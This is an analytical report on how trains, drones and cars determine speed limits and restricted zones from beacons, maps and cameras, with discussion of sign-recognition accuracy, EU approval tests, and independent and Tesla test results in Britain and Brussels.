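Beacons between the rails give the train its position. Europe's Rail's *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025) explains that the train identifies the last group of beacons it passed and measures how far it has travelled since, mainly by counting wheel turns. The computer then calculates where the front of the train probably is, together with a confidence interval, which runs from the rearmost to the foremost place where the front could be. UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers, sets the permitted measuring error in UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability*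 (2023) at 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled:

| Distance since the last beacon group (m) | Largest permitted error, forwards or backwards (m) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 500 | 30 |
| 1,100 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 105 |

At the next group of beacons the interval shrinks again. UNISIG requires the computer to calculate a safe interval even when the equipment malfunctions.

A confidence interval of this kind is much wider than a typical error. For a future positioning system, Europe's Rail asks for an accuracy of 5 metres, but it accepts an interval of up to 60 metres either way on the open line and up to 10 at points and stopping places. It treats a true position outside the interval as unacceptable, whereas a train without a trustworthy position may still move under the responsibility of staff.

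The train must obey a lower limit as soon as the front end of the interval reaches it. Two kilometres after the last beacon, the train can have to slow down about 100 metres too early, and Europe's Rail lists shortening this distance among the railways' needs. A car could allow for its own position error in the same way, by braking for a 30 km/h zone earlier by the size of that error. But the interval only covers distance along the track, which is enough when the system already knows which track the train is on. It would not help the car that cannot tell whether it is on a motorway or a service road.

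ETCS therefore has an official source for the limit and a strict bound on the position error. It still failed on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales. On the evening of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer restarted automatically without loading the temporary speed restrictions, but a display wrongly showed them as loaded, according to Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. The next morning four trains ran without the restrictions. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reports, in a 2019 document of the same title, that one of them approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the temporary limit was 30 km/h to give people using the crossing enough warning. There was no accident.

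A train that knew its position to the centimetre would have done the same, because the detected limit was too high and the train had no other source to compare it with. Maps and official data can make compliance more likely but not certain, because the vehicle then depends on the survey, the update process and its own localisation. In Europe, road operators can sign their messages electronically, so a car can check who sent a limit and whether anyone has altered it. van de Sluis and colleagues point out that a trusted sender can still send an outdated limit, and they are developing software that compares the operator's message with the map and the camera.

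### Drones and the end of DJI's no-fly blocks

The Chinese drone maker DJI voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013 to stop pilots from flying into restricted airspace by accident. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot when it was near a zone and would not fly into it. DJI had drawn the zones itself, and they did not quite match the official ones. benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports that pilots outside any official zone sometimes could not take off.

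On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its own zones in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the blocks into warnings. The new map matched the law more closely, but enforcement became weaker, which shows that which map to use and how strictly to enforce it are separate decisions. DJI (2025) argued that the operator bears final responsibility, and that authorities can now enforce the rules more easily because drones broadcast an identity signal called Remote ID.

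DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, disagreed, referring to "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). Engadget adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, and that a DJI drone of that size had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before. The collision is a fair objection to relying on Remote ID, but it happened while DJI's blocks were still in place, so it doesn't show that the blocks prevent such accidents.

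DJI had begun a similar change in Europe in January 2024. Since January 2026, its drones with a European class marking have used only the official national maps. Even so, Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* warns Czech pilots that a clear map in DJI's app does not make a flight legal. They still have to check the national map for their planned height and time and for temporary restrictions. A zone may begin only a few tens of metres from the takeoff point.

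Even with an official map, position error is still a problem at the edge of a zone. *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (sUAS News, 2026) describes restrictions the FAA proposed in 2026 around critical sites. They would generally reach from the ground to 400 feet and stay entirely within the site's property lines. A drone whose position estimate can be off by 5 metres would have to stay at least 5 metres outside the zone's edge to be sure of not crossing it.

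A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. If a learned controller flies the drone with no pilot watching, the software has to enforce the zone itself.

### Emergency messages and heavy lorries in California

Since 1 July 2026, the California law that FindLaw reproduces has let emergency officials send a driverless-car manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The manufacturer has two minutes to pass the direction on to its fleet. The message must include an initial duration, which officials can extend. The law covers only vehicles that operate without a human operator on board.

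This solves the problem of maps that are months out of date, but it doesn't remove the delay. In two minutes a car at 25 mph travels about 1.3 kilometres, and the law sets no deadline for it to leave the area. Officials may also identify the place by a street address or an intersection. An address has no boundary, so somebody has to decide how much of the surrounding street to include, and an error would affect the whole fleet. If a car ends up in the wrong place, officials can telephone a remote operator. The manufacturer must ensure that an operator answers within 30 seconds and can immobilise the car or have it move as officials direct.

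Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, heavy driverless lorries may use local roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations, and only where the road permits vehicles of that weight. The aim is to keep them out of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres.

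The speed limit also helps determine which streets a vehicle is allowed to use. If the map shows 30 mph on a residential street where the sign shows 25, the route planner may send a lorry down a street that it is not allowed to use. The lorry would still be breaking that restriction if it kept to 25 mph.

The DMV originally wanted manufacturers to submit every route and local road. It dropped the requirement after they objected that the lists would be a burden to maintain as their operations grew. Instead, the department will review regular operating data and each manufacturer's safety case, which is its argument and evidence that the vehicles are safe. It can also ask for details after an incident. So it will have no complete list of streets to compare with its own records before the lorries set out.

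## Finding the limit from cameras

A forward-facing camera can detect limits that a map misses, such as one on a sign that a road crew put up that morning or one currently shown on an electronic motorway sign. Its software has to find the sign in the image, read it, decide whether it applies to this lane and this vehicle, remember the limit, and decide when it no longer applies. A mistake at any of these steps can make the detected limit wrong.

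### Finding and reading the sign

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from chip maker Qualcomm that finds signs up to 200 metres away. At that distance a sign may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, and a car at 108 km/h passes it less than seven seconds later. A neural network marks each region of the image that looks like a sign. A tracker links the marks from frame to frame, so that fifty views of one sign count as one.

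Tracking a sign is difficult because it moves slowly across the image while it is distant, then quickly towards the edge in the last few metres. Ordinary trackers assume steady motion and tend to lose the sign. The Qualcomm tracker also allows for acceleration. On a set of deliberately hard scenes, it found 74% of the signs, and 71% of its detections were real signs, compared with 73% and 66% for the detector working on single frames.

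Other software then reads the patch of image. Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, cut out the digits and recognised them one by one. Their system found and read about 90% of the main speed signs correctly. Software also needs to read the small plates under a sign. Mobileye (2023), which supplies camera systems to many carmakers, uses text recognition to read school hours and vehicle weights, as well as the town names that mark the start of an urban limit in parts of Europe.

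A system trained in one region can do badly in another. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories, and they warn that high benchmark accuracy does not guarantee robust results on real roads. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries. It scored 0.55 there, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.38 on their own data from more than 60 countries. Both sets used the same sensors, so the difference lay in the roads and signs.

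### Weather, glare and the owner's manual

Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of its current owner's manual, lists several dozen conditions in which the system may work abnormally. The sign may be dirty, bent, partly behind an object, or obscured by rain, snow, fog or low sun. The car may be going too fast for the camera to see the sign clearly, or following another vehicle too closely. Some entries concern signs that the camera can see clearly, such as a sign on a nearby road, a sign on another vehicle, or a minimum speed that the system mistakes for a maximum. Kia's version for another market adds the sudden change of light under a bridge.

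The system may also fail to operate for 15 seconds after the driver starts the car, and a car moving at 30 km/h covers 125 metres in that time. Kia does not say how often any of these conditions causes an error, and it leaves the driver responsible for keeping to the limit.

Recent measurements differ on how much weather affects sign recognition. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of one system on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed-limit signs in construction zones. The system recognised 21 of the signs (54%), never got a number wrong, and reported one sign that wasn't there. It missed the others because its predictions were unstable in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. It also read the limit on all three electronic message boards that the camera captured clearly, but could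 not reliably read the four that were blurred or only partly captured.

In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), one research detector's score for traffic signs fell from 0.338 in default conditions to 0.140 in fog and 0.076 in rain.

The Qualcomm system did far better, missing 0.49% of the signs in 221,068 recorded sequences. Its miss rate was 0.52% in clear weather, 0.44% in heavy rain and 0.72% in fog. The rate was higher on motorways (1.16%) than in any weather category, probably because a faster car gets fewer views of each sign. At night it was 0.17%, but Lazar and colleagues caution that the people who checked the recordings may also have overlooked distant signs in the dark.

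This system had a laser scanner, and road signs reflect laser light strongly. The 0.49% also covers only finding a sign, not reading its number. A car with only cameras in night rain would probably perform closer to the construction-zone result, although 39 signs are too few to establish a rate.

### Whether the sign applies

The Qualcomm system treats a sign as irrelevant if it is more than 100 metres away or shows its back. For the rest, Lazar and colleagues tested a rule that marks a sign as relevant if it stands within 5 metres of the nearest lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. The rule kept 89% of the relevant signs, but only 64% of the signs it marked as relevant had any bearing on the car's own route. The lane geometry comes from a map, so even a system that reads signs by camera may need a map and a good position estimate to decide which signs to obey.

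At a motorway exit, often only a small arrow plate under the speed sign shows that the limit applies to the exit. Bargeton and colleagues' system detected about 80% of these plates. If it read 90% of the main signs, and missed plates and signs independently, it would read the number but miss the arrow at 18% of such exits (0.9 × 0.2). A car staying on the motorway would then mistake an exit limit of 70 for its own.

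*A complete system to determine the speed limit* (Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai, 2011) describes a system that combined a map with a camera and later gained software to read the plates and follow the lane markings. Adding the software raised the share of kilometres with the right limit from 67% to 86% on a 65-kilometre drive, almost all of it motorway.

Researchers now score how well a model reads a rule separately from how well it assigns the rule to lanes. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) trains a model using the average of the two scores as the reward. The lane score is the number of correct assignments divided by the total number of predicted and true assignments, counting matches once. If a model reads an exit sign perfectly but assigns it to both the exit lane and the motorway lane beside it, it gets 1 for reading and ½ for lanes, so its reward is 0.75. The reward is fairly high even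 though the error would make a car in the motorway lane brake for no reason.

### Remembering the limit and letting it lapse

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the memory of four production cars. They showed each stationary car a sign for one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. All three cars that could read speed limits still displayed the limit.

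The cars displayed the new limit only as they passed the sign's position. This is legally correct, because the limit starts there. But the controller needs the limit earlier than the driver does, so that the car can brake before it reaches the sign.

Memory helps with missed signs but makes false ones worse. If glare hides a real sign in half of the frames, the car can still read it in the other half. But if the software mistakes a sticker on a lorry for a sign, even briefly, the car may keep the false limit.

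After reading a speed limit sign, the car needs a rule for when that limit stops applying. In France, according to Puthon and colleagues, a sign overrides the general limit until a new sign appears or the car leaves the road. Elsewhere, an ordinary limit may end at the next junction. A car that keeps a limit too long may apply a country road's limit of 90 on a residential street.

Bargeton and colleagues' system replaced a limit with the map's once the reading was too old, provided no nearby road had a different limit. A camera-only car has no map to fall back on, and just dropping old readings would be a poor substitute. If the software dropped every limit after two kilometres, it would lose a zone's limit halfway through a four-kilometre drive inside that zone.

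### One missed sign, several kilometres

Because the car keeps its limit until something replaces it, accuracy per sign can be very different from accuracy per kilometre. On a hypothetical 20-kilometre trip with ten signs, the camera reads nine but misses the one at the entry to a 30 zone, where the car then drives for 4 kilometres. It has read 90% of the signs but had the right limit for only 80% of the distance, and all the wrong kilometres are on residential streets. If it had instead missed a repeated 120 sign on the motorway, it would still have read 90% of the signs, but the miss would not have affected the limit.

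Repeated signs helped in the construction-zone test. The system recognised only 54% of the signs, but in nine of the ten clips it recognised at least one. If the authorities mark a zone with only one sign, at its entrance, a system that misses that sign has no later one to recognise.

Puthon and colleagues measured accuracy by distance on four routes totalling 264 kilometres. Their camera software used a sign reader that Bargeton's group had developed, which had a success rate of about 90% per sign. Working alone, the software had the right limit for 45% to 93% of the distance, depending on the route. Missed signs explain only part of the error, because much of the road had no sign to read.

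Since short zones hardly affect a total by distance, an engineer who wants to know about residential streets should count missed zone entries separately.

### Signs that somebody has altered

Wang and colleagues also tested whether deliberately altering a sign would make their four cars miss it. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, with three runs each. The alteration had no effect in 28 combinations, including all 18 with a speed-limit sign. In the other two, one car missed a stop sign in all three runs. However, the tests took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, which are easy conditions for a camera.

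A later test had the opposite result. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two commercial systems accepted a false sign in 97% of drives, with ten drives per scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children, neither of which applied.

The two results are compatible. Wang's team tried to make cars miss a real sign, and that attack has to keep working the whole time the car is approaching the sign. A false sign has to be detected only once, because the car stores the limit. A false 5 km/h limit wouldn't cause speeding, but a car that slowed to it automatically could brake hard in front of other traffic.

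Training can reduce the problem. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ordinary and hardened versions of four networks each classified four photographs of one altered speed-limit sign. The ordinary versions were right in 6 of 16 cases and the hardened versions in 12. The test was small and used photographs taken from less than 5 metres away, so it gives little evidence of how the networks would perform in a car approaching at speed.

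### Inferring a limit without a sign

When there is no sign to read, the software can guess the limit from how the street looks. *Learning from Maps* (2016) labelled street images with speed limits from a map and trained a network to predict the limit from the picture. The network predicted far too low a limit for a 50 mph road with one lane in each direction, because such roads rarely have a limit that high. It had learned the usual limit for each kind of road, so it will tend to be wrong wherever an authority has made an exception.

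Mobileye uses a similar method for signs that are missing, worn or hidden. Its networks identify the type of road from the surroundings and use it to estimate the limit. The company says its system was the first to meet the EU requirements for speed assistance with cameras alone, and that six independent laboratories certified it. The certificates show that the whole system passed the EU tests, but not how often the inferred limits are right.

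A car could also use the speed of surrounding traffic as a further clue to the limit, much as Google uses traffic patterns to help keep the speed limits in Google Maps up to date. But other drivers may be speeding. At the zone with the parked van, their speed could mislead the car, because the drivers ahead passed the same hidden sign and may have missed it too.

### The sign behind the van, in numbers

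How likely is a 30 zone if the camera has reported no sign? All the numbers here are invented. One street in five is a 30 zone. On the other streets, the camera correctly reports no sign 99% of the time. At the entrance to a 30 zone, it misses the sign with probability *q*. Bayes' rule then gives

P(30 zone | no sign seen) = 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8 × 0.99).

If 200 of 1,000 streets are 30 zones and the camera misses 10% of entry signs, it reports no sign at 20 of the zones and at 792 of the other 800 streets. When it reports no sign, the chance that the car is in a 30 zone is therefore 20 in 812, or 2.5%. If the camera misses 40% of entry signs, slightly fewer than were missed in the construction-zone test, the chance rises to 80 in 872, or 9.2%.

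Both figures use an average miss rate for all entrances. At this entrance a van covers the whole sign, so *q* is 100% and the chance is 20.2%, practically the same as before the camera looked. To use the right figure, the car has to notice that the van blocks the place where a sign would stand. Lazar and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how much of a sign is hidden, but it works only on signs the detector has already found, so it can't assess a sign that stays completely hidden.

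The look of the street can raise the estimate again. Suppose that narrow carriageways with front doors on the pavement are three times as common in 30 zones as elsewhere. Seeing one triples the odds, so the chance of being in a 30 zone rises from 20% to 43%. Whether the controller should then slow down depends on how bad it would be to slow down needlessly compared with speeding in a 30 zone.

Repeated frames can make the software overconfident, just as repeated position readings can in map matching. If it treated ten pictures of the entrance as independent, each with a 10% chance of missing the sign, it would put the chance of a 30 zone at about one in 36 billion. But the van is in all ten pictures, so the true chance is still about one in five.

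More frames help against errors that change from one frame to the next, such as motion blur. Puthon and colleagues therefore let the system's confidence in a sign grow with the number of successive frames in which it recognised the sign. The same method would make the system very confident in a speed-limit sticker on a lorry it had followed for a minute. A second sign on the opposite pavement would be much better evidence than another ten frames of the lorry.

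### Combining the map and the camera

Many cars have both a camera and map data for finding the speed limit. Of the 56 cars that the safety-rating programme Euro NCAP tested in 2019, 26 used only a camera to find the limit and 17 used map data, according to TomTom's *Speed Limit Maps*. Hyundai's owner's manual page *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist (ISLA)* describes a system that uses both detected signs and the navigation system.

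The software first has to make sure that the sign and the map's limit apply to the same stretch of road. A camera sees a sign before the car reaches the stretch it governs, so the software should compare the sign with the map's limit for the next segment, or wait until the car gets there.

If the two still disagree, the simplest rules are to take the newest reading, which is normally the camera's, or the lowest. The table shows the limit in km/h that each rule gives in five invented cases.

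| Case | Map | Camera | Limit in force | Newest wins | Lowest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 30 zone, old map | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sticker on a lorry | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Exit sign, car stays on the motorway | 120 | 70 | 120 | 70 | 70 |
| Roadworks over, map not updated | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Car on an exit lane, both sources wrong | 80 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

"Newest wins" typically fails by letting one irrelevant sign replace a correct limit, while "lowest wins" typically makes the car too slow. Suppose each source is too high on 5% of streets and too low on another 5%, and their errors are independent. Taking the lowest gives too high a limit on only 0.25% of streets, because both sources have to be too high at once, but it gives too low a limit on almost 10%. A limit that is too low can cause dangerous sudden braking, and Mobileye warns that drivers who get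 false alerts may switch the system off.

Weighting by confidence is meant to avoid both errors. Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, multiply the camera's score for each possible sign by a weight from the map. In their example, the sign showed 80, but the digits were off-centre and the camera software scored 60 at 0.50 and 80 at 0.45. The map listed 80 for that stretch of motorway. A sign that agreed with the map got a weight of 1 and other plausible signs got 0.7, so the score for 60 fell to 0.35, while 80 stayed at 0.45 and was chosen.

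The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer if the sign is a genuine 60 for roadworks and the camera gets an equally poor view of it. The system would again choose 80, which is now 20 km/h above the limit. With these weights, the system chooses 60 over the map's 80 only if the camera's score for 60 is more than 1.43 times its score for 80. Weighting therefore typically errs by relying too heavily on whichever source the designer favoured. Bahlmann and colleagues admit that they tuned their weights rather ad hoc.

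They also assumed that the true limit is never higher than the limit on the map. If an authority raises a limit from 70 to 90 and the map hasn't been updated, the new sign gets a weight of zero, and the car will reject it however clearly it appears on camera.

Puthon and colleagues used a different kind of weighting, Dempster-Shafer theory, in which part of the belief from each source can stay undecided. Suppose the belief from the map is 0.6 for a limit of 50 and 0.4 undecided, while the belief from the camera is 0.7 for a limit of 30 and 0.3 undecided. Combining them gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for 30, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for 50, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 undecided. The remaining 0.42 is conflict, where the sources support different limits. The method discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 48% for 30, 31% for 50 and 21% undecided. A high conflict value shows that at least one source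 is probably wrong, so it is worth recording before the software discards it.

On all four routes in sunny or unspecified weather, this combination did at least as well as the map alone. On a cloudy repeat of one route, the map was right on 27% of the distance, the camera on 17%, and the combination on 87%. The last figure is surprising because even if the map and camera were never right on the same stretch, they would cover only 44% between them. The system also kept earlier limits in memory and could choose a limit that neither source ranked first, which may explain part of the difference. The 87% comes from a single drive, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

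Weighting the two sources cannot help when both give the same wrong answer. Bargeton and colleagues met this case on an exit lane with a limit of 50. The position estimate still placed the car on the main road, so the map gave 80. The camera read an 80 sign on the left that was meant for the main road. Their system got the limit right because it detected the lane change with the camera and ignored any increase in the limit while the car was on an exit lane.

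Such a rule works only in situations its designers have thought of. The team tested theirs on several typical cases and expected that others, such as a sign between two adjacent roads, might need more rules.

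## How often deployed vehicles get the limit right

Testers of finished cars rarely see the map's limit and the camera's reading separately, so they record the displayed limit or the car's speed and compare it with the legal limit. In 2026 one team found that a Tesla in Britain displayed the right limit for almost 98% of the distance. Another found that a Tesla in Brussels displayed the wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches the team tested. The two teams tested on different roads with different software, and they also counted errors differently.

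### The EU approval test

Before a manufacturer can sell a car with intelligent speed assistance in the EU, the system has to pass tests set by the European Commission. In the sign test, testers choose at least three different numbered signs, some of them electronic, and make sure they aren't in the car's map. The car must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign, which is 67 metres at 120 km/h. A similar test uses signs that imply a limit without stating it, such as one with a crossed-out number.

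Three signs are a small sample, and a system that reads only 70% of signs would still get all three right about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The manufacturer must therefore also document that the system handles every other numbered sign in the EU's catalogue.

The main test is a 400-kilometre drive on public roads. The manufacturer, the approval authority and the testing laboratory agree on the route beforehand. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of it, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The laboratory may stop after 300 kilometres if the score has settled, and it may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test. The score is

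TP_D = (distance with the correct limit ÷ total distance) × 100%,

where TP_D stands for "true positive distance". To pass, a system needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road.

Suppose that 100 kilometres of the route are urban, and 20 of those are in 30 km/h zones. A car that shows 50 km/h in all of these zones, but the correct limit everywhere else, passes with 80% on urban roads and 95% overall.

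The score also counts some wrong limits as correct. A car on a French motorway may show the dry-weather limit of 130 km/h in the rain, because the Commission lets systems assume the most common condition. The Commission also does not require a car to recognise a sign that is covered, damaged or in view for less than a second, so the test excludes a sign hidden behind a parked van.

A manufacturer that knows the route in advance could check its map for just those roads. For the rest of the EU, the Commission asks for documents showing how the manufacturer checked the system and any map it uses, but it doesn't require a test drive. The test also takes place when the map is new. Manufacturers have to maintain the accuracy for 14 years after they build the car, but they only have to offer free map updates once a year for seven years. If the owner stops updating the map, the car may no longer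 be able to pass the test.

The 90% mark applies to a system that helps a human driver. The Commission allows speed assistance to switch off while an automated system, such as automated lane keeping, controls the speed and monitors for hazards. A car can therefore pass the test without being assessed on how well it determines limits when it drives itself.

### Thatcham's tests on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars and rates their risk for insurers, drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for more than three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Together the cars covered a little over 4,500 miles. The team scored each car by distance, as in the EU test, and by whether it displayed the right limit each time the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world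 tests* adds that the team ignored delays of up to two seconds.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars reached the EU's 90% mark on real roads, so the gap that Thatcham reports comes mainly from scoring the same drive in two ways. A car can score well by distance and still make many errors where the limit changes. The MG reached the mark while getting about one change in four wrong.

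Together, the two scores also allow a rough estimate of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but for only 8.7% of the distance. If its errors all began at a change of limit, they lasted on average about a third of the distance between changes (8.7 ÷ 25.7). For the Tesla the figure is about an eighth. Either the cars failed mostly on short stretches, such as a village street between two country roads, or they corrected themselves partway along. The first would be much worse for a pedestrian in the village, because the car would have the wrong limit all the way through.

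Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the cars. If each car drove 1,500 miles and met a new limit only once every five miles, it would have passed 300 changes. The margin of error for the MG's 74.3% would then be about 5 percentage points, and the BMW's figure was 16 points higher.

Three cars are a small sample, and Thatcham told Autocar that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. Both scores also count a limit that is too high the same as one that is too low, although only the first kind of error leads a car to speed. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph in either direction, while those of the BMW, which had the best scores, were much larger.

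A score taken only where the limit changes can also miss false readings between those points. All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) quotes Al-Ani's proposal to filter out any number that is not a legal limit in that country. This would be easy and would remove the 100 mph reading, but it would not remove a false reading of 40 mph on a 30 mph street, because 40 mph is a legal limit in Britain.

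Thatcham wants regulators to score cars on changes of speed limit as well as on distance, and Al-Ani suggests a minimum score of 90%. Only the BMW would have passed. The proposal makes sense for residential streets, where zones are short and barely affect a score based on distance. Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance of both the MG and the BMW 5 Series "adequate" after 60-mile drives. It is moving to about 1,200 miles per car in at least three European countries.

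### Tesla's supervised system in Brussels

Thatcham tested what cars displayed, and in July 2026 the Belgian group Johanna.be also tested how fast a car went when its learned controller was driving. The group covered about 400 kilometres in one new Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The tests ran for 41 hours, from 17:00 on 20 July to 10:00 on 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. Press accounts describe the tests as lasting three days.

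Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* describes a test whose systematic part included 29 road segments in the Brussels region with a limit of 30 km/h. The car drove some of them more than once, for a total of 59 passes in dry weather. The testers used the standard driving mode, allowed no speed margin and switched off the setting that adapts the maximum speed to traffic, so the driver's settings can't explain any speeding.

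*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (Johanna.be, 2026) reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving sped on 55% of the 30 km/h segments and in 42% of the 20 km/h residential zones. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* gives matching counts of 16 of 29 segments and 5 of 12 zones.

The group also gives an average speed of 44 km/h. According to Auto.cz, this is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on each segment where it broke the limit. The car's average speed on those segments must have been lower, though several news reports repeat the figure as though the car had cruised at 44. The figure also leaves out the 13 segments where the car kept to 30. Johanna.be cites the World Health Organization for the claim that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30. That comparison applies to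 the car's typical peak speed on the segments where it was speeding, and a driver who brakes before the collision would hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

Scoring by segment can also make speeding look more frequent than scoring by pass does. If the car speeds on 30% of passes, and every segment gets two independent passes, it will speed at least once on 51% of the segments (1 − 0.7²). With 59 passes over 29 segments, the actual difference could be about this large, or close to zero if the car behaved the same way each time it drove a street.

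Traffic improved the car's results. In clearly signed 30 km/h zones where no queue or red light slowed it down, the car sped in 59% of cases, and the average maximum speed was nearly 46 km/h.

The car showed its driver a limit that was too high on about 90% of the 30 km/h segments (about 26 of the 29), but it broke the limit on only 16. So on at least ten segments it displayed the wrong limit and still drove at 30 km/h or less. Traffic, a narrow street or the network's learned tendency to drive slowly in such places may have kept its speed down. A test that recorded only speed would have missed these errors.

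In many cases the car read the sign correctly but then switched to the wrong limit. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the screen briefly showed a 30 sign, then changed the limit to 50 a few seconds later without the car passing another sign, and that the car adjusted its speed to match. A better camera would not have prevented this error, because the software already had the right limit.

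Autoblog.nl also reports that a Citroën C3 with an ordinary sign reader recognised every sign on the same stretches and always showed 30, so the signs were legible. But a system that only keeps the last number it has read would probably also show the right limit every time on stretches that begin with a 30 sign. It would do badly on a route where the limit often changes without a numbered sign.

Results were similar in the residential zones. Where the car exceeded 20 km/h, its maximum speed averaged about 26 km/h, and in two-thirds of the zones it displayed too high a limit, usually 30 or 50. On six cycle streets it never displayed the correct limit of 30, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, which Belgian law forbids there. The driver had to stop some of these attempts. The group also praises the car as careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

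Johanna.be is an advocacy group for the people who would benefit most from slower cars. It chose the streets, tested one car with one version of the software, and published its results shortly before a possible EU vote on the system. It had already asked the Dutch and Flemish authorities to reconsider their approvals. These are reasons to doubt that the 55% rate holds for Brussels as a whole, let alone for Europe. The errors themselves are harder to doubt, because the group published videos of some of them and anyone with the same car can repeat the drives.

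In comments to Reuters, the Flemish transport ministry did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson called the technology a learning system that adapts over time and said the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). But a driver who relies on the display to supervise the car will see a limit of 50 and have no reason to intervene.

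### Tesla's fixed routes and the Dutch approval

Tesla reports very different figures from its own tests in Europe. It sent cars along fixed routes in six major cities and counted each encounter with a predefined road element, such as a roundabout or a crossing, as a test. The cars passed more than 99% of over 230,000 tests, and Tesla classed no event as safety-critical. They passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones, 3,471 of 3,539 with digital speed signs, and 196 of 199 on living streets (shared residential streets like the Belgian 20 km/h zones).

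The table gives the failures in both sets of tests. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true failure rates that fit the result. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna.be, 30 km/h segments | Car exceeds the limit | 16 of 29 | 55% | 38–72% |
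| Johanna.be, 20 km/h zones | Car exceeds the limit | 5 of 12 | 42% | 19–68% |
| Tesla, school zones | Driver intervenes | 3 of 652 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.3% |
| Tesla, living streets | Driver intervenes | 3 of 199 | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% |
| Tesla, digital speed signs | Driver intervenes | 68 of 3,539 | 1.9% | 1.5–2.4% |

The intervals for residential streets are far apart, so chance alone can't explain the difference. The different standards in the second column probably explain much of it. Suppose a car enters 100 zones with a 30 km/h limit and reaches 44 km/h in 55 of them, but the driver takes over only once because nobody is near the road. The car fails 55% of the time by Johanna.be's standard and 1% of the time by Tesla's. Both figures could be accurate, but only Johanna.be's directly measures whether the car obeyed the limit.

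The intervals also assume that the tests are independent, which is doubtful in both cases. Johanna.be did not choose its streets at random. Tesla's cars followed fixed routes, so the 652 school-zone tests may come from far fewer zones, and a car that handles a zone well once will probably do so again. If the tests came from 20 zones, they would be good evidence about those 20 but much weaker evidence about other zones.

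Tesla also has an interest in the result, since it presents the tests as evidence for exemptions from European rules. It argues that safety comes from the car and an attentive driver together, and that the system shouldn't be judged on its manoeuvres alone. Assessing the car and driver together is reasonable for collision risk, but it doesn't help establish whether the system detects the limit, because a driver can prevent a crash without correcting the speed. Tesla's engineering fleet drove roughly 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision that Tesla attributes to the system, but for the same reason this is little evidence about speeding. Tesla's study of how fast its cars drive compared with surrounding traffic doesn't show that they detected the right limit either.

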